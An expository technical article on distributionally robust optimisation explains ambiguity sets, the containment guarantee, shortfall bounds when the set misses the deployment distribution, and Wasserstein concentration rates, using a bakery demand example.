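# When the uncertainty set misses the true distribution: guarantees and practice in distributionally robust learning

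## Background: training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making a decision, or training a statistical model, when the probability distribution behind the data is uncertain. It considers a set of distributions that might describe the data and picks the model whose worst average loss across the set is lowest. The usual approach instead picks the model that does best on the available data. DRO began in operations research as a way to order stock without knowing demand. Machine learning researchers adopted it later, partly to stop models from fitting noise in small samples and partly to prepare them for conditions that differ from those in training.

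### Empirical risk minimisation and its two weaknesses

Write $\theta$ for the parameters of a model, $z$ for a data point (in supervised learning, an input together with its label) and $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the loss the model incurs on that point. One would like to minimise the expected loss under the distribution the model will meet. Nobody observes that distribution. What one has is a training sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from an unknown data-generating distribution $P_0$, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) makes do with the average over the sample:

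$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta,z_i).$$

This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training point.

Suppose a bakery must decide how many loaves to bake each morning. On four days, customers asked for 10, 10, 10 and 14 loaves. A wasted loaf costs as much as a missing one, so the loss is $|z-\theta|$, where $z$ is the number of loaves demanded and $\theta$ is the number baked. The ERM solution is to bake 10 loaves, which gives an average loss of one loaf over the four days, the lowest possible.

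Four days is a small sample, though. If customers actually want 14 loaves every second day, the true expected loss of baking 10 is two loaves, twice the estimate. The estimated loss of the chosen model also tends to be too low, because minimising it favours models that look better on the sample than they are. Several fields discovered this problem separately. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), lists its names: overfitting in machine learning, the optimizer's curse in decision analysis, and error maximisation in finance.

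More data cures that weakness, but it doesn't help with the other one, which is that conditions change. ERM takes the training data as they are. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that supervised learning assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. If an office block opens next to the bakery, ten years of old sales records will give a very precise estimate of the earlier demand, but demand will have changed.

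### The DRO problem

DRO replaces the single empirical distribution with a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

The expectation is the average loss of model $\theta$ if the data follow $P$. The maximum over every $P$ in the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ (many papers call it the uncertainty set) is the worst-case loss of $\theta$, and the outer minimum picks the model whose worst-case loss is smallest. The worst distribution depends on the model, as if an opponent picked the demand after seeing the bakery's choice. If the set contains the distribution on which the model will be judged, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's expected loss under that distribution.

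The solution depends heavily on the choice of $\mathcal P$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) places DRO between two older methods. If $\mathcal P$ contains a single distribution, DRO is ordinary stochastic optimisation, and ERM is the case where that distribution is $\hat P_n$. If $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution on the possible values of $z$, only the worst value matters, and the problem becomes classical robust optimisation. For example, if demand for bread can lie anywhere from 0 to 50, robust optimisation ignores the four days of sales and bakes 25 loaves, since any other number allows a larger miss.

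Herbert Scarf posed the first well-known problem of this kind in 1958. A newsvendor must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand, and Scarf looked for the order quantity that maximizes worst-case expected profit. The name came much later; Rahimian and Mehrotra trace it to a paper by Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye.

### Four kinds of ambiguity set

Scarf's set is a moment set. It fixes some averages and admits every distribution that matches them:

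$$\mathcal P=\{P:\ \mathbb E_P[z]=\mu,\ \mathbb E_P[(z-\mu)^2]=\sigma^2\}.$$

The bakery's four days have mean 11 and variance 3. Among all distributions with those two moments, the worst for a supply of 10 loaves puts probability 1/4 on a demand of 8 and 3/4 on a demand of 12, although neither demand occurred on those days. The expected loss is 2 loaves. Baking 11 loaves lowers the worst-case loss to $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, so here the robust choice differs from that of ERM. Moment sets are often easy to compute with, but very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, and more data do not remove the resulting excess of the worst-case loss over the true loss. Kuhn and colleagues note that even knowing the moments exactly would not, in general, be enough to recover the optimal value under the true distribution.

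That drawback led researchers in the 2010s to build sets as neighbourhoods. Such a set contains every distribution within a radius $r$ of a centre, called the nominal distribution, which is usually $\hat P_n$. The radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. For a given centre and radius, the choice of distance determines which distributions are in the set.

A φ-divergence measures distance through ratios of probabilities. For a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1)=0$, the ball is

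$$\mathcal P=\Big\{P:\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\hat P_n}\Big[\phi\Big(\frac{P(z)}{\hat P_n(z)}\Big)\Big]\le r\Big\}.$$

The choice $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\phi(s)=(s-1)^2$ gives the Pearson χ²-divergence. In the bakery, a χ²-ball of radius 1/3 lets the weight of the busy day rise from 1/4 to 1/2, with 1/6 left for each of the three quiet days. The expected loss of baking 10 loaves is again 2. A ball of any radius contains only reweightings of the observed points, so none of its distributions gives any probability to a demand of 15. The nominal probability of 15 is zero, so any positive probability there would make the ratio infinite, and for these two choices of $\phi$ the divergence would be infinite too.

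The rule has exceptions when $\phi$ grows only linearly, as it does for the total variation distance. The general definition of the divergence then stays finite when a distribution puts some mass on unseen points, so the ball can include such distributions. Much of the literature excludes them by defining the ball to contain only distributions supported on the observed points.

A Wasserstein ball prices movement instead. Picture two distributions as two piles of sand; the distance between them is the least cost of carrying one into the shape of the other. Formally, for an exponent $p\ge1$ and a distance $d$ between data points,

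$$W_p(P,\hat P_n)=\Big(\min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{(z,\hat z)\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,\hat z)^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},\qquad \mathcal P=\{P:\ W_p(P,\hat P_n)\le r\},$$

where $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution that says how much mass travels from each $\hat z$ to each $z$. With $p=1$ and a radius of one loaf, the worst distribution for the bakery can carry the busy day from 14 loaves to 18. A quarter of the mass travels four loaves, which uses up the budget, and the expected loss is once more 2. A demand of 18 appears nowhere in the data.

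Another worst case moves a tenth of the busy day's mass by 40 loaves, which gives the same Wasserstein distance and the same expected loss. With $p=1$, a tiny probability mass can therefore move very far, and for some losses the worst case exists only as a limit in which a vanishing amount of mass moves to infinity. Setting $p=2$ penalizes long moves more heavily, so the worst distribution shifts each of the four days by exactly one loaf, away from 10. For a broad class of losses, Kuhn and colleagues explicitly construct the worst distribution, in which, in general, each training point moves or splits into a few pieces that move.

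The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares distributions through the averages of smooth test functions:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P_n)=\max_{\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\le 1}\ \mathbb E_P[f(z)]-\mathbb E_{\hat P_n}[f(z)],\qquad \mathcal P=\{P:\ \mathrm{MMD}(P,\hat P_n)\le r\}.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is a space of functions built from a kernel, which measures how similar two points are, and the norm limits how large and how jagged $f$ may be. The 1-Wasserstein distance has the same form, with test functions whose slope is at most 1, but the two distances behave differently when points are far apart. The widely used Gaussian kernel gives all distant pairs of points nearly the same score, so beyond a certain range, moving probability farther barely increases the MMD. In an MMD ball of radius 0.1 with that kernel, about 7 per cent of the bakery's probability can move to any level of demand. The worst-case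 loss is above 3.7 if demand is capped at 50 loaves, and infinite without a cap. An MMD ball therefore needs a bounded loss, or a bounded range of data, more than a Wasserstein ball does.

### A small radius acts as regularisation

Regularisation is the standard remedy for overfitting: add to the average training loss a penalty on complicated or unstable models. DRO with a small radius turns out to do nearly the same thing. For Wasserstein balls, Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives the relation as

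$$\max_{P:\,W_p(P,\hat P_n)\le r}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,z)]\ =\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,z_i)\ +\ r\,V(\theta)\ +\ \text{a smaller remainder}.$$

The term $V(\theta)$ measures how strongly the loss varies as the data point moves. For $p=1$ it is the Lipschitz norm, the steepest rate at which the loss can change anywhere. For $p=2$ it is the gradient norm $\big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta,z_i)\|_*^2\big)^{1/2}$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm that measures how far a data point moves. The gradient is with respect to the data, not the parameters, so the penalty is larger for models whose loss changes sharply when an input shifts slightly. For $p=2$ and a loss with a smooth gradient, the remainder is at most a constant times $r^2$. When the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the penalty shrinks at the same rate and the remainder shrinks roughly like $1/n$.

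In linear regression with absolute error, where the inputs can move but the labels cannot, the 1-Wasserstein penalty is $r$ times a norm of the coefficients, which is a familiar regulariser. In the bakery example, the penalty doesn't change the decision. The loss $|z-\theta|$ has slope 1 however many loaves the bakery bakes, so the 1-Wasserstein ball adds the same amount to every choice and the robust answer remains 10 loaves. The penalty changes the decision only when models differ in how sharply their losses change with the data.

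φ-divergence balls penalise a different quantity, the spread of the losses across the training sample. For the χ²-ball the worst-case loss is at most the average loss plus $\sqrt{r\cdot\mathrm{Var}}$, where Var is the variance of the losses, and Kuhn and colleagues prove that other smooth divergences behave alike when the radius is small. The bakery's four losses have variance 3, so a radius of 1/3 adds exactly one loaf to the average of one. Here DRO has a computational advantage over the penalty it imitates. Minimising a mean plus a variance can be intractable even when the loss is convex in the parameters, whereas a worst-case expected loss stays convex.

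### Two jobs, and two meanings of "the true distribution"

The regularisation result concerns the first of DRO's two uses, guarding against sampling error. In this setting, the model will face fresh data from $P_0$, the same distribution that produced the training sample, and the only problem is that $\hat P_n$ estimates $P_0$ imperfectly. The ambiguity set represents this estimation error, so it should shrink as $n$ grows, and in the limit DRO should agree with ERM.

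The second purpose is to guard against distribution shift, where the model will face a deployment distribution $Q$ that differs from $P_0$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) treats this as a separate case and gives the example of malicious actors who manipulate the data after deployment. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider less hostile changes: hidden subpopulations, shifts in the inputs, and unmodelled effects of time. Here the radius represents the size of the shift, so a larger sample gives no reason to reduce it. Gao makes the same distinction, separating work motivated by shift, which holds the radius fixed, from work in which the radius falls with the sample size.

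The shape of the set also affects which futures it covers. A χ²-ball around the bakery's record covers a future with more busy days, and at radius 1/3 up to half of all days can be busy. It does not cover a future with busier days than any on record, but a Wasserstein ball can.

The phrase "the true distribution" appears in both literatures, but it means $P_0$ in a theorem about sampling error and $Q$ to someone who deploys a model. Kuhn and colleagues, for instance, assume throughout their chapter on statistical guarantees that test data come from $P_0$, and they explicitly leave out results on transfer from one distribution to another. A set can contain $P_0$ and still miss $Q$. According to Li (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, existing analyses typically bound either the loss in the source environment, where the training data arose, or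 the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set. Li instead bounds the excess loss under the shifted distribution, both for DRO and for robust satisficing, a related method in which the user specifies an acceptable loss rather than a radius.

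## How containment produces the guarantee

If the ambiguity set includes the data-generating distribution $P_0$, a condition called containment, then a model's worst-case loss over the set is an upper bound on its loss under $P_0$. Practitioners usually build the set from a random training sample, so containment holds only with some probability, and the guarantee holds with at least that probability.

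### The theorem and its proof

Write $R_P(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[\ell(\theta,z)]$ for the expected loss of model $\theta$ under a distribution $P$. The theorem, as Kuhn and colleagues give it in their survey, reads as follows. If

$$\Pr\big(P_0\in\mathcal P\big)\ \ge\ 1-\eta,$$

then

$$\Pr\Big(R_{P_0}(\theta)\le\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(\theta)\ \text{ for every }\theta\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\eta.$$

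The probability is over the draw of the training sample. With $\eta=0.05$, if many analysts each collected a sample from $P_0$ and built a set the same way, we would expect at least 95 per cent of them to get a valid bound. For the model $\hat\theta$ that DRO picks, the bound is the optimal value of the DRO problem.

If $\mathcal P$ contains $P_0$, the maximum risk over $\mathcal P$ is at least $R_{P_0}(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Containment holds with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the sample, so the bound does too.

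Kuhn and colleagues omit the proof as immediate. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, prove the Wasserstein case in two sentences. They can do this because the only statistical step is showing that the ball contains $P_0$, and they have already done that using a much harder existing theorem.

### What the theorem does without

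ERM has no such shortcut. The average training loss is an unbiased estimate of the true loss for a model chosen without looking at the data, but it tends to be too low for the model that ERM selects. The standard remedy is to bound the largest estimation error over all models, $\max_\theta|R_{P_0}(\theta)-R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)|$. This error grows with the richness of the model class, measured, for example, by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. The resulting bound on the true loss is the average training loss plus an error term, typically of order $1/\sqrt n$.

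The containment theorem needs neither the complexity measure nor the error term. Whether $\mathcal P$ contains $P_0$ does not depend on $\theta$, so when it does, the bound holds for all models at once, however many there are. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, call such a bound exact because the number computed from the sample is itself the upper bound.

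In an extreme case, a model memorises its training points, so that its loss is 0 on each of them and 1 everywhere else. Its average training loss is 0, but its expected loss under $P_0$ is 1 if $P_0$ is continuous. The worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius is also 1, because the ball includes distributions in which every training point has moved slightly, to where the loss is 1.

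The difficulty now lies in the data rather than the model class, because the radius must cover the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. That distance can be large when each data point has many components.

A valid bound on the loss of $\hat\theta$ is also not the same as a good $\hat\theta$. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make this point and then extend the argument to the excess loss, the gap between $\hat\theta$ and the truly best model $\theta^*$:

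$$\Pr\big(R_{P_0}(\hat\theta)-R_{P_0}(\theta^*)>\varepsilon\big)\ \le\ \Pr\big(P_0\notin\mathcal P\big)+\Pr\Big(\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(\theta^*)-R_{P_0}(\theta^*)>\varepsilon\ \Big|\ P_0\in\mathcal P\Big).$$

If the uncertainty set contains the true distribution, the true loss of $\hat\theta$ is at most its worst-case loss, which is at most the worst-case loss of $\theta^*$ because $\hat\theta$ minimises worst-case loss. The excess loss is therefore at most the gap between the worst-case and true losses of $\theta^*$. Any two distributions in a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ are at most $2r$ apart, so if the loss of $\theta^*$ has slope at most $L$, the excess is at most $2rL$, regardless of the losses of the other models in the class.

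In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) describe the practical benefit: robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver" as long as the set contains the true distribution, whereas ERM over-promises and under-delivers.

Researchers still apply this argument in new settings because it requires so little. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) applies it to sequences of decisions, assuming that one can tune the radii until the sets contain the true distribution at any desired confidence level. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Multi-Source Data* (2026) applies it to training across several participants with their own data, where the true distribution is a mixture of the local ones. One way to ensure containment there is for every local set to contain its own local distribution. If each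 of ten sets misses with probability 1 per cent, the probability that all ten contain their distributions may be as low as 90 per cent. The paper adds a second way. When the participants' distributions are similar enough, a single local set can contain them all, and therefore their mixture.

### The bound can hold without containment

Containment is sufficient but not necessary for the bound. Suppose a data point can be A, B or C, and a model's losses on them are 0, 0 and 1. Their frequencies in the training sample are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the average training loss is 0.1.

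Let the ambiguity set be a total variation ball of radius 0.05 around these frequencies. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Here it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the three values. The worst distribution in the ball shifts 0.05 of probability from A or B to C, which raises the loss to 0.15. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows more generally that, for small radii, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus the radius times the gap between the highest and lowest losses.

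If the true distribution is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), its distance from the training frequencies is 0.2, four times the radius, but the true loss is 0.1 and the bound still holds. If the true distribution is instead (0.4, 0.38, 0.22), the distance is only 0.12, but the true loss is 0.22, which exceeds the bound by 0.07. The bound holds in the first case because the shift only moves probability between A and B, and the model does equally well on both. For this model, the bound holds for every distribution that gives C a probability of at most 0.15, and most of those lie outside the ball.

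Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn think the theoretical radius is too cautious, partly because of this same effect. Even when the ball misses $P_0$, the optimal worst-case loss may still be higher than the lowest loss achievable under $P_0$.

One should not conclude that containment is a technicality. Add a second model, with losses of 0, 1 and 0. Its worst-case loss is 0.45, and the picture reverses:

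| True distribution | Distance to the set | First model (bound 0.15) | Second model (bound 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.15 | true loss 0.10; holds | true loss 0.60; fails by 0.15 |
| (0.4, 0.38, 0.22) | 0.07 | true loss 0.22; fails by 0.07 | true loss 0.38; holds |

The theorem's bound is supposed to hold for every model at once, but under each of these distributions it fails for at least one. In general, when there are finitely many outcomes and the uncertainty set is closed and convex, as this ball is, every distribution outside the set has some assignment of losses for which the bound fails. This follows from the separating hyperplane theorem. Containment is therefore necessary and sufficient for the bound to cover all possible losses, but it is not always necessary for the bound to cover a particular model. DRO would pick the first model here, and whoever deploys that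 model cares only about the third column.

### How far the bound can fall short

When the bound fails, the size of the failure has a limit. Let $Q$ be the distribution on which someone will judge the model, whether or not it equals $P_0$, and let $P$ be any member of $\mathcal P$. Then

$$R_Q(\theta)=R_P(\theta)+\big[R_Q(\theta)-R_P(\theta)\big]\ \le\ \max_{P'\in\mathcal P}R_{P'}(\theta)+\big[R_Q(\theta)-R_P(\theta)\big].$$

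We still need to bound the bracket, the change in expected loss between $P$ and $Q$. Kuhn and colleagues explain in their survey that the total variation distance is the largest difference between the averages under $P$ and $Q$ of any test function with values between 0 and 1. Subtracting $a$ from a loss that ranges from $a$ to $b$ and dividing by $b-a$ gives such a function, so the bracket is at most $(b-a)$ times the total variation distance. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the 1-Wasserstein distance is the same largest difference, but over test functions with slope at most 1. If the loss has slope at most $L$ (its Lipschitz constant), the bracket is therefore at most $L$ times the 1-Wasserstein distance.

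Since $P$ was any member of the set, one may choose the member closest to $Q$. This gives the shortfall inequality:

$$R_Q(\theta)-\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(\theta)\ \le\ (b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}(Q,\mathcal P)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_Q(\theta)-\max_{P\in\mathcal P}R_P(\theta)\ \le\ L\,W_1(Q,\mathcal P).$$

The distance from $Q$ to the set $\mathcal P$ is the distance from $Q$ to the nearest member of $\mathcal P$. *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models* (2024) uses the same definition. When $Q$ belongs to $\mathcal P$, this distance is zero and the inequality reduces to the containment bound.

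The total variation version is a special case of the Wasserstein version. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that total variation is the Wasserstein distance obtained when any two distinct points are 1 apart, and that the steepest slope of the loss is then its range. In an appendix to *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024), Tsang and Shehadeh prove a more general result, that the worst-case losses over two ambiguity sets differ by no more than the distance between the sets, measured by the largest change in expected loss for any decision. Applying one half of their proof to a set containing only $Q$ gives the shortfall inequality.

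If $Q$ lies at distance $D$ from the centre of a total variation or 1-Wasserstein ball with radius $r < D$, its distance to the ball is $D-r$. One nearest member is the mixture of $Q$ and the nominal distribution with weight $r/D$ on $Q$. In the three-outcome example, the distribution (0.4, 0.38, 0.22) is therefore $0.12-0.05=0.07$ from the ball. The losses span a range of 1, so the shortfall can be at most 0.07, and the first model's shortfall equals this bound. The distribution (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is 0.15 from the ball. Under it, the second model falls short by 0.15 and the first does not fall short.

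We can check the Wasserstein version on the bakery example. With a radius of one loaf, the worst-case loss of baking 10 was 2. Suppose the office block next door adds four customers a day, so that demand goes from 10, 10, 10 and 14 loaves to 14, 14, 14 and 18. The new distribution is four loaves from the old one, which puts it three loaves outside the ball. Because the loss $|z-10|$ has slope 1, the inequality lets the true loss exceed the bound by up to 3. The true loss is now 5, so it exceeds the bound by exactly 3. If demand had instead fallen by two loaves a day, the new distribution would still lie outside the ball, but the true loss would be exactly 2 and the bound would hold.

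The inequality is useful, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because nobody observes the distance from the deployment distribution $Q$ to the set. It limits how far the expected loss under $Q$ can exceed the guaranteed bound only if we assume a limit on that distance. It also requires a loss with a finite range or a finite slope. Squared error on unbounded data has neither, so a tiny probability of an extreme value can raise the expected loss by any amount.

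*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) reports a bound for a model trained by ordinary ERM when the training and deployment distributions may differ but both belong to a given set. The model's deployment loss exceeds the best loss achievable under the training distribution by at most a statistical error plus the total variation diameter of the set. This bound assumes that the set contains $Q$. The shortfall inequality drops that assumption, and its penalty depends on the distance from $Q$ to the set rather than on the set's diameter.

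### Four ways to miss the distribution

The simplest failure is a radius too small for the sampling error. Suppose again that the bakery's customers really want 14 loaves every second day. That distribution is one loaf away from the four-day record in 1-Wasserstein distance, so a ball with a radius of half a loaf misses it. The worst-case loss of baking 10 loaves is then 1.5, but the true loss is 2. Some failures of this kind are expected, since a confidence level of $1-\eta$ allows a miss in a fraction $\eta$ of samples. More data help because the nominal distribution approaches $P_0$.

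A set with the wrong support is harder to fix. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a Kullback-Leibler ball contains a continuous $P_0$ with probability 0 because it only reweights the observed points, and neither a larger radius nor a larger sample changes that. Wasserstein balls do not have this limitation, but they can still exclude the true distribution if the modeller restricts the data to a range that is too narrow. If the bakery caps demand at 50 loaves and a festival brings 80 customers, no ball restricted to that range contains the true distribution.

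The choice of distance in the shortfall inequality matters a great deal here. The total variation distance between a continuous distribution and any reweighting of a finite sample is 1, the largest possible value, so the total variation version of the inequality is uninformative. The Wasserstein distance from $P_0$ to the same Kullback-Leibler ball is at most the distance from $P_0$ to the empirical distribution, and can be small. The bound can therefore be nearly right for a loss with a moderate slope, even though containment fails completely.

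Contaminated samples cause a third kind of miss. In the statistician Peter Huber's model, a fraction of the observations comes from an arbitrary other distribution. The nominal distribution then converges to the wrong distribution as the sample grows, so an uncertainty set whose radius shrinks with $n$ eventually excludes the clean distribution. Suppose the bakery always bakes 10 loaves and records sales instead of demand, so a day with 14 customers is recorded as 10. If this happens on a quarter of all days, the true demand distribution stays one loaf away from the recorded one no matter how many years the records cover, and a set with a smaller radius misses it.

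If the sample is contaminated, the radius has to cover the contamination as well as the sampling error, so choosing it requires knowing roughly how bad the contamination is. *Distributionally Robust Learning in Survival Analysis* (2025) trains a model of the time until an event such as death. It treats its sample as contaminated, but its performance guarantee still relies on a Wasserstein ball that includes the true distribution with high confidence.

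Finally, the deployment distribution may have changed, as it did when the office block opened. The theorem can still be correct, but it then bounds the loss only on the kind of data the model used to receive. By the triangle inequality, a 1-Wasserstein ball contains $Q$ if its radius is at least the sampling error plus the distance from $P_0$ to $Q$. We can estimate the sampling error with statistical theory, given assumptions about $P_0$, but we can't estimate the distance from the old sales records, because they don't show how many people will work in the new offices.

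### Sets that contain the truth and are still useless

One can always ensure containment by making the uncertainty set large enough. In the three-outcome example, a total variation ball of radius 0.9 contains every distribution on A, B and C. The guarantee is then certain to hold but useless, because both models have a worst-case loss of 1, the highest loss either could incur. DRO can no longer distinguish them, although their training losses are 0.1 and 0.4.

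Azizian and colleagues locate the point at which this happens for 2-Wasserstein balls around $P_0$. Their critical radius $\rho_c$ satisfies

$$\rho_c^2=\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim P_0}\Big[\tfrac12\,d\big(z,\ \text{the points where }\ell(\theta,\cdot)\text{ is largest}\big)^2\Big],$$

where the factor ½ comes from their definition of the distance. At a larger radius there is at least one model for which the ball includes a distribution that puts all its mass on the worst possible data points. The worst-case loss of that model is its maximum loss and no longer depends on $P_0$ or on the radius.

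Less extreme sets can also make DRO too cautious. Tsang and Shehadeh observe that, for many popular ambiguity sets, the worst-case distribution is supported on only a few points even when the true distribution is continuous, so DRO often guards against unlikely scenarios. They propose minimising a weighted average of the training loss and the worst-case loss. This amounts to DRO over a smaller set, which the true distribution is more likely to fall outside.

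Unlike all four failures of containment, an oversized set gives a true bound. It is also easier to notice, because the loss on fresh data from $P_0$ will be far below the worst-case figure. The same test cannot reveal that the deployment distribution has moved outside the set.

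## How large the set must be to contain the distribution

The uncertainty set must be large enough to contain the data-generating distribution $P_0$ but small enough to give a useful bound. Whether such a size exists depends on the distance that defines the set. No such size exists for φ-divergence balls when the data are continuous. Wasserstein balls can contain a continuous distribution, but in high dimensions the required radius hardly shrinks as data accumulate.

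### φ-divergence balls and continuous data

A continuous distribution gives probability zero to any single point, and so also to the $n$ training points taken together. The empirical distribution gives those same points probability one. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 0 at every training point and infinite everywhere else. Under the general definition that Kuhn and colleagues use in their survey, the divergence is then

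$$D_\phi(P_0,\hat P_n)=\phi(0)+\phi^\infty,\qquad \phi^\infty=\lim_{s\to\infty}\frac{\phi(s)}{s}.$$

Because $\phi$ is convex, $\phi(s)\le\phi(0)+s\,\phi^\infty$ for every $s$, so the divergence between two distributions is at most $\phi(0)+\phi^\infty$. Every continuous distribution has exactly this divergence from a finite sample, so a $\phi$-divergence ball around the sample either excludes every continuous distribution or includes every distribution.

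For the Kullback-Leibler and Pearson χ²-divergences, $\phi^\infty$ is infinite, so no finite radius is enough. For the total variation distance, $\phi(0) + \phi^\infty = 1$, so a ball of radius 1 contains every distribution. The likelihood divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with its two arguments exchanged. Its $\phi^\infty$ is 1, so its balls can include distributions with mass on unseen points. But its $\phi(0)$ is infinite, so every distribution in a ball of finite radius must put some probability on each training point, which rules out continuous distributions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give this argument about training points when they reject Kullback-Leibler sets.

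If the data can take only finitely many values, φ-divergence balls can contain $P_0$. A Kullback-Leibler or χ²-ball does so only if every possible value has appeared in the sample. A likelihood ball does not have this restriction, and its radius can be set using classical statistics. Kuhn and colleagues note that the ball consists of the distributions that pass a G-test, a standard check of observed frequencies against expected ones. With three possible outcomes and 100 observations, the test at the 5 per cent level gives a radius of $5.99/200$, or about 0.03.

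That radius shrinks like $1/n$, but it also grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outcomes. A questionnaire with 20 yes-or-no answers has about a million possible outcomes, so the radius is small only when the sample contains many millions of responses. Rounding continuous data into bins has the same problem, because ten bins per coordinate make $10^d$ cells in $d$ dimensions.

### The concentration theorem for Wasserstein balls

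Wasserstein balls do not have this support problem. Choosing their radius requires knowing how far a sample of size $n$ tends to lie from the distribution that produced it. For this, DRO researchers now most often use a theorem by Nicolas Fournier and Arnaud Guillin. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn built their finite-sample guarantee on it.

The theorem needs $P_0$ to have light tails. For some exponent $a>1$,

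$$A=\mathbb E_{z\sim P_0}\big[\exp(\|z\|^a)\big]<\infty.$$

Bounded data always satisfy this, and so do Gaussian data, with any $a$ below 2. The exponential distribution does not, and neither does the log-normal distribution, a common model of demand. Under the assumption, for any dimension $d$ other than 2,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P_0,\hat P_n)\ge r\big)\ \le\ \begin{cases}c_1\exp\big(-c_2\,n\,r^{\max(d,2)}\big)& \text{if } r\le 1,\\ c_1\exp\big(-c_2\,n\,r^{a}\big)& \text{if } r>1,\end{cases}$$

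where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. Two dimensions need a slightly more complicated formula. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\eta$ and solving for $r$ gives a radius at which the ball contains $P_0$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Once $n$ is at least $\log(c_1/\eta)/c_2$, that radius is

$$r_n(\eta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(d,2)}.$$

In ten dimensions, raising the confidence level in this formula from 95 to 99.9 per cent increases the radius by less than 9 per cent if $c_1$ is at least 1, because $\eta$ is inside a logarithm, which is itself inside a tenth root. The sample size is inside the same tenth root, so collecting more data reduces the radius only slightly.

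The constants are hard to obtain in practice because they depend on $d$, $a$ and $A$, and the last two are properties of the unknown distribution that cannot be determined from the sample. Suppose a distribution places one millionth of its probability at a point at distance 10 from the origin. A sample of 10,000 points will miss that point 99 times out of 100, yet with $a=1.5$ it alone adds about 54 million to $A$. Anyone using the theorem must therefore assume a bound on the tails.

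For practical use, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise calibrating the radius by cross-validation or the bootstrap instead of using this formula. One can work out the constants from the proof, but the resulting ball is larger than necessary and misses $P_0$ far less often than the stated $\eta$. The formula also does not use the observed values in the sample.

### The curse of dimensionality

Even if the constants were known and equal to 1, the radius would still be proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it would take $2^d$ times as much data. The third column below gives $n^{-1/d}$ for 10,000 data points, or $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension. The last column gives a lower bound on the distance between the empirical distribution and the true one, for any sample of 10,000 points from data spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1.

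| Dimension | Data needed to halve the radius | Rate at $n=10{,}000$ | Smallest possible distance, uniform data on a unit cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 0.01 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 100 | about $10^{30}$ times | 0.91 | 2.25 |

In ten dimensions, reducing the rate from 0.40 to 0.01, the value of $n^{-1/2}$ at 10,000 data points, would take $10^{20}$ points. The 2-Wasserstein distance has a slower rate in low dimensions. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives the rate for a general exponent $p$ as $n^{-1/\max(d,2p)}$, so with $p=2$ even one-dimensional data get only $n^{-1/4}$, which is 0.1 at 10,000 points.

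One might hope for a sharper theorem, but the floor shows that the exponent itself cannot improve. Draw a small ball of radius $t$ around each training point. If $V$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the $n$ small balls together cover a volume of at most $nVt^d$. For uniform data on the unit cube, at least a share $1-nVt^d$ of the true probability therefore lies farther than $t$ from every training point. Any transport plan has to carry that probability at least a distance $t$. Adding up over all $t$ gives

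$$W_1(P_0,\hat P_n)\ \ge\ \frac{d}{d+1}\,(nV)^{-1/d}.$$

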